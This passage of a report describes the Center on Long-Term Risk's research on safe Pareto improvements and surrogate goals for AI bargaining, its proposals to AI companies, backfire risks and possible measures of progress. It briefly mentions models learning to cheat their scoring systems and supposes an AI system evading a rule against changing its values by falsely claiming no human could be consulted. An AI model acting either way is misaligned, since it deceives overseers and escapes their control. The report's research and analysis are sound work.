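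CLR's research on personas spread much faster than work on SPIs. AI companies already train models, so they can use a finding about training at once, whereas a finding about bargaining between powerful AI systems concerns a situation they do not yet face. After CLR's researchers helped to discover emergent misalignment, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others did follow-up work, according to CLR. Anthropic also found that inoculation prompting, the remedy that Tan and colleagues tested, stopped models from learning to cheat their scoring systems. Anthropic did some of its work at the same time as CLR, so CLR cannot claim all the credit.

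### Proposals to AI companies

In 2025 CLR began drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to make powerful AI systems more likely to use SPIs. It planned to turn them into concrete, practical requests during 2026. In February 2026 it held a workshop on the drafts, where outside participants advised it to clear up more of the theory and to test AI models for unambiguously bad behaviour, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026). CLR included both suggestions in the agenda it published in April. It was still planning then to write a "pitch" for companies' technical staff.

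DiGiovanni wants companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort, and does not propose expensive changes to training. He imagines a developer who forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

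A company's safety team might disagree that the exception carries little risk. The rule exists to stop an AI system from deciding for itself when its values may change, and a system could try to evade it by claiming that nobody was available to ask. The size of the risk depends on how well developers could check such a claim, which has more to do with alignment than with game theory.

To make the pitch more persuasive, CLR wants examples of current models making mistakes about SPIs, such as endorsing an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives or wrongly concluding that a rival would exploit an SPI. It has posted a brief report on its first tests for such mistakes. DiGiovanni also plans to cite historical precedents such as single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

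By mid-2026, CLR had not reported that any AI company had adopted or tested an SPI. The closest thing to a practical trial is an experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues on surrogate goals in language models. It was not a company project, and they trained GPT-3.5 in April 2024 through a service that OpenAI sells to the public. CLR described the project in its review of 2023, more than two years before the paper appeared.

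Besides checking how models responded to threats, the researchers ran standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness to see whether a surrogate goal damaged anything else. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, while simple instructions and additional training had strong unwanted effects in some tests. A company that wanted to try surrogate goals would therefore know which method to start with, but it would have to repeat the work on a current model.

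The Center on Long-Term Risk says that progress on SPIs is "bottlenecked" by its very limited capacity. It arranged a four-week online course for August 2026, partly to find people it could hire. People worried about s-risks have committed more than $18 million to cooperative AI, but work on SPIs, the one proposal aimed directly at their central fear, is short of staff because most of the money went to CAIF and FOCAL, whose aims are broader.

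### How promoting a good idea could backfire

Even successful efforts to promote SPIs might do harm. CLR reported in its review of 2025 that it had been studying when such efforts "might actually undermine" SPIs. The clearest danger is that companies may build AI systems that bargain harder if they expect failed negotiations to be harmless. Oesterheld has described the same problem on a longer timescale, where someone who expects to give an AI system a surrogate goal in 20 years might make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train it.

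Suppose that 2 per cent of serious disputes between AI systems would end in a destructive clash. A campaign then persuades enough companies to adopt SPIs that they cover 80 per cent of disputes. But companies set their systems' demands before they know which rivals will take part, and because they expect to be protected, they set them higher. Bargaining now fails in 15 per cent of all disputes. It does no damage in the 80 per cent that are covered, but in the other 20 per cent it is as destructive as ever, so real clashes make up

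0.2 × 0.15 = 3 per cent

of all disputes, compared with 2 per cent before. The campaign would have won over most of the industry and still made things worse. It would have helped only if the failure rate had stayed below 10 per cent.

Training interventions could also have unintended effects. A model that has learned not to make hasty commitments might delay a commitment that an SPI depends on. DiGiovanni therefore prefers to correct narrow mistakes in reasoning and leave a model's general style of bargaining alone. He also plans to keep CLR's benchmark of reasoning about SPIs private by default, because AI companies could use it to train models in general conceptual reasoning.

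CLR calls its work on such dangers "strategic readiness". Taylor (2025) explained in *Summer Update 2025* that many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks backfire, so CLR wanted tools for deciding which ones help and when to use them. The work applies to personas as well as SPIs, since an attempt to remove spite from AI systems could also backfire. For 2026, CLR planned to identify the conditions under which it could act safely and the outside events that would show it was time to act.

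This caution makes sense for people who most fear a future worse than extinction, because a mistake could bring one about. But waiting has drawbacks too. DiGiovanni himself warns that early AI systems or their makers may soon rule out SPIs by accident, and in 2021 CLR was already calling its ideas too uncertain to use. Much of the readiness research is private, so outsiders cannot tell what would persuade CLR to act. If CLR published a few of the signs it is waiting for, outsiders could at least check whether they had appeared.

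### What could be measured

The harm these funders want to prevent is unlikely and lies in the future. If their research halved the chance of a catastrophic conflict, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, there would most likely be no catastrophe with or without the research. Even someone looking back from the far future therefore could not tell whether it had helped.

It is also unclear what would have happened without the money. The Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowship paid for Oesterheld's part in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, and the US National Science Foundation sponsored the founding paper on SPIs, so some of the theory could evidently attract other funding once it existed. But it might not have existed without the money, because Oesterheld had worked out some of the ideas at CLR's predecessor. A company's adoption of an SPI policy would be just as hard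 to interpret. DiGiovanni expects AI systems to use SPIs by default in most cases, so many of the systems it covered would have behaved well without it.

Several intermediate results are easier to check.

| Measure | What would count as progress | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Use by outsiders | People with no ties to these funders extend the theory of SPIs | None in the earlier work that Sauerberg and Oesterheld list |
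| Scope of the theory | A method finds SPIs in more games, and larger ones | New methods beat older ones in randomly generated games |
| Models' commitments | Models less often endorse commitments that rule out SPIs | CLR has published a brief first report |
| Models' reasoning | Models answer questions about SPIs correctly | Mostly poor, in DiGiovanni's informal experience |
| Threateners' behaviour | Threats do not increase when the target has a surrogate goal | No test yet |
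| Company practice | A developer adopts a rule that keeps SPIs possible | None reported by CLR |

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose the test on random games as a general way to compare methods. The test is objective and easy to repeat, but real disputes are not random, and a method that works in most random games could fail in the few that matter. The tests of models' commitments are closer to the real concern. They will need to be large, because DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases. If a model failed in 1 per cent of them, researchers would need about 300 cases for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

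The test of threateners matters most for surrogate goals, because the argument for surrogate goals assumes that threats do not become more common. Researchers could run the test now with two language models, one making threats and the other receiving them. If threats increased sharply in the test, CLR would have good reason to revise its proposals before taking them to companies.

None of these measures would show how good the unpublished work is. To assess that, CLR could carry out the outside assessment it first planned for 2021, with reviewers reading the private documents in confidence and publishing only their verdict. The assessment would be most informative if some reviewers came from game theory or AI safety and had never taken money from CLR or Macroscopic.
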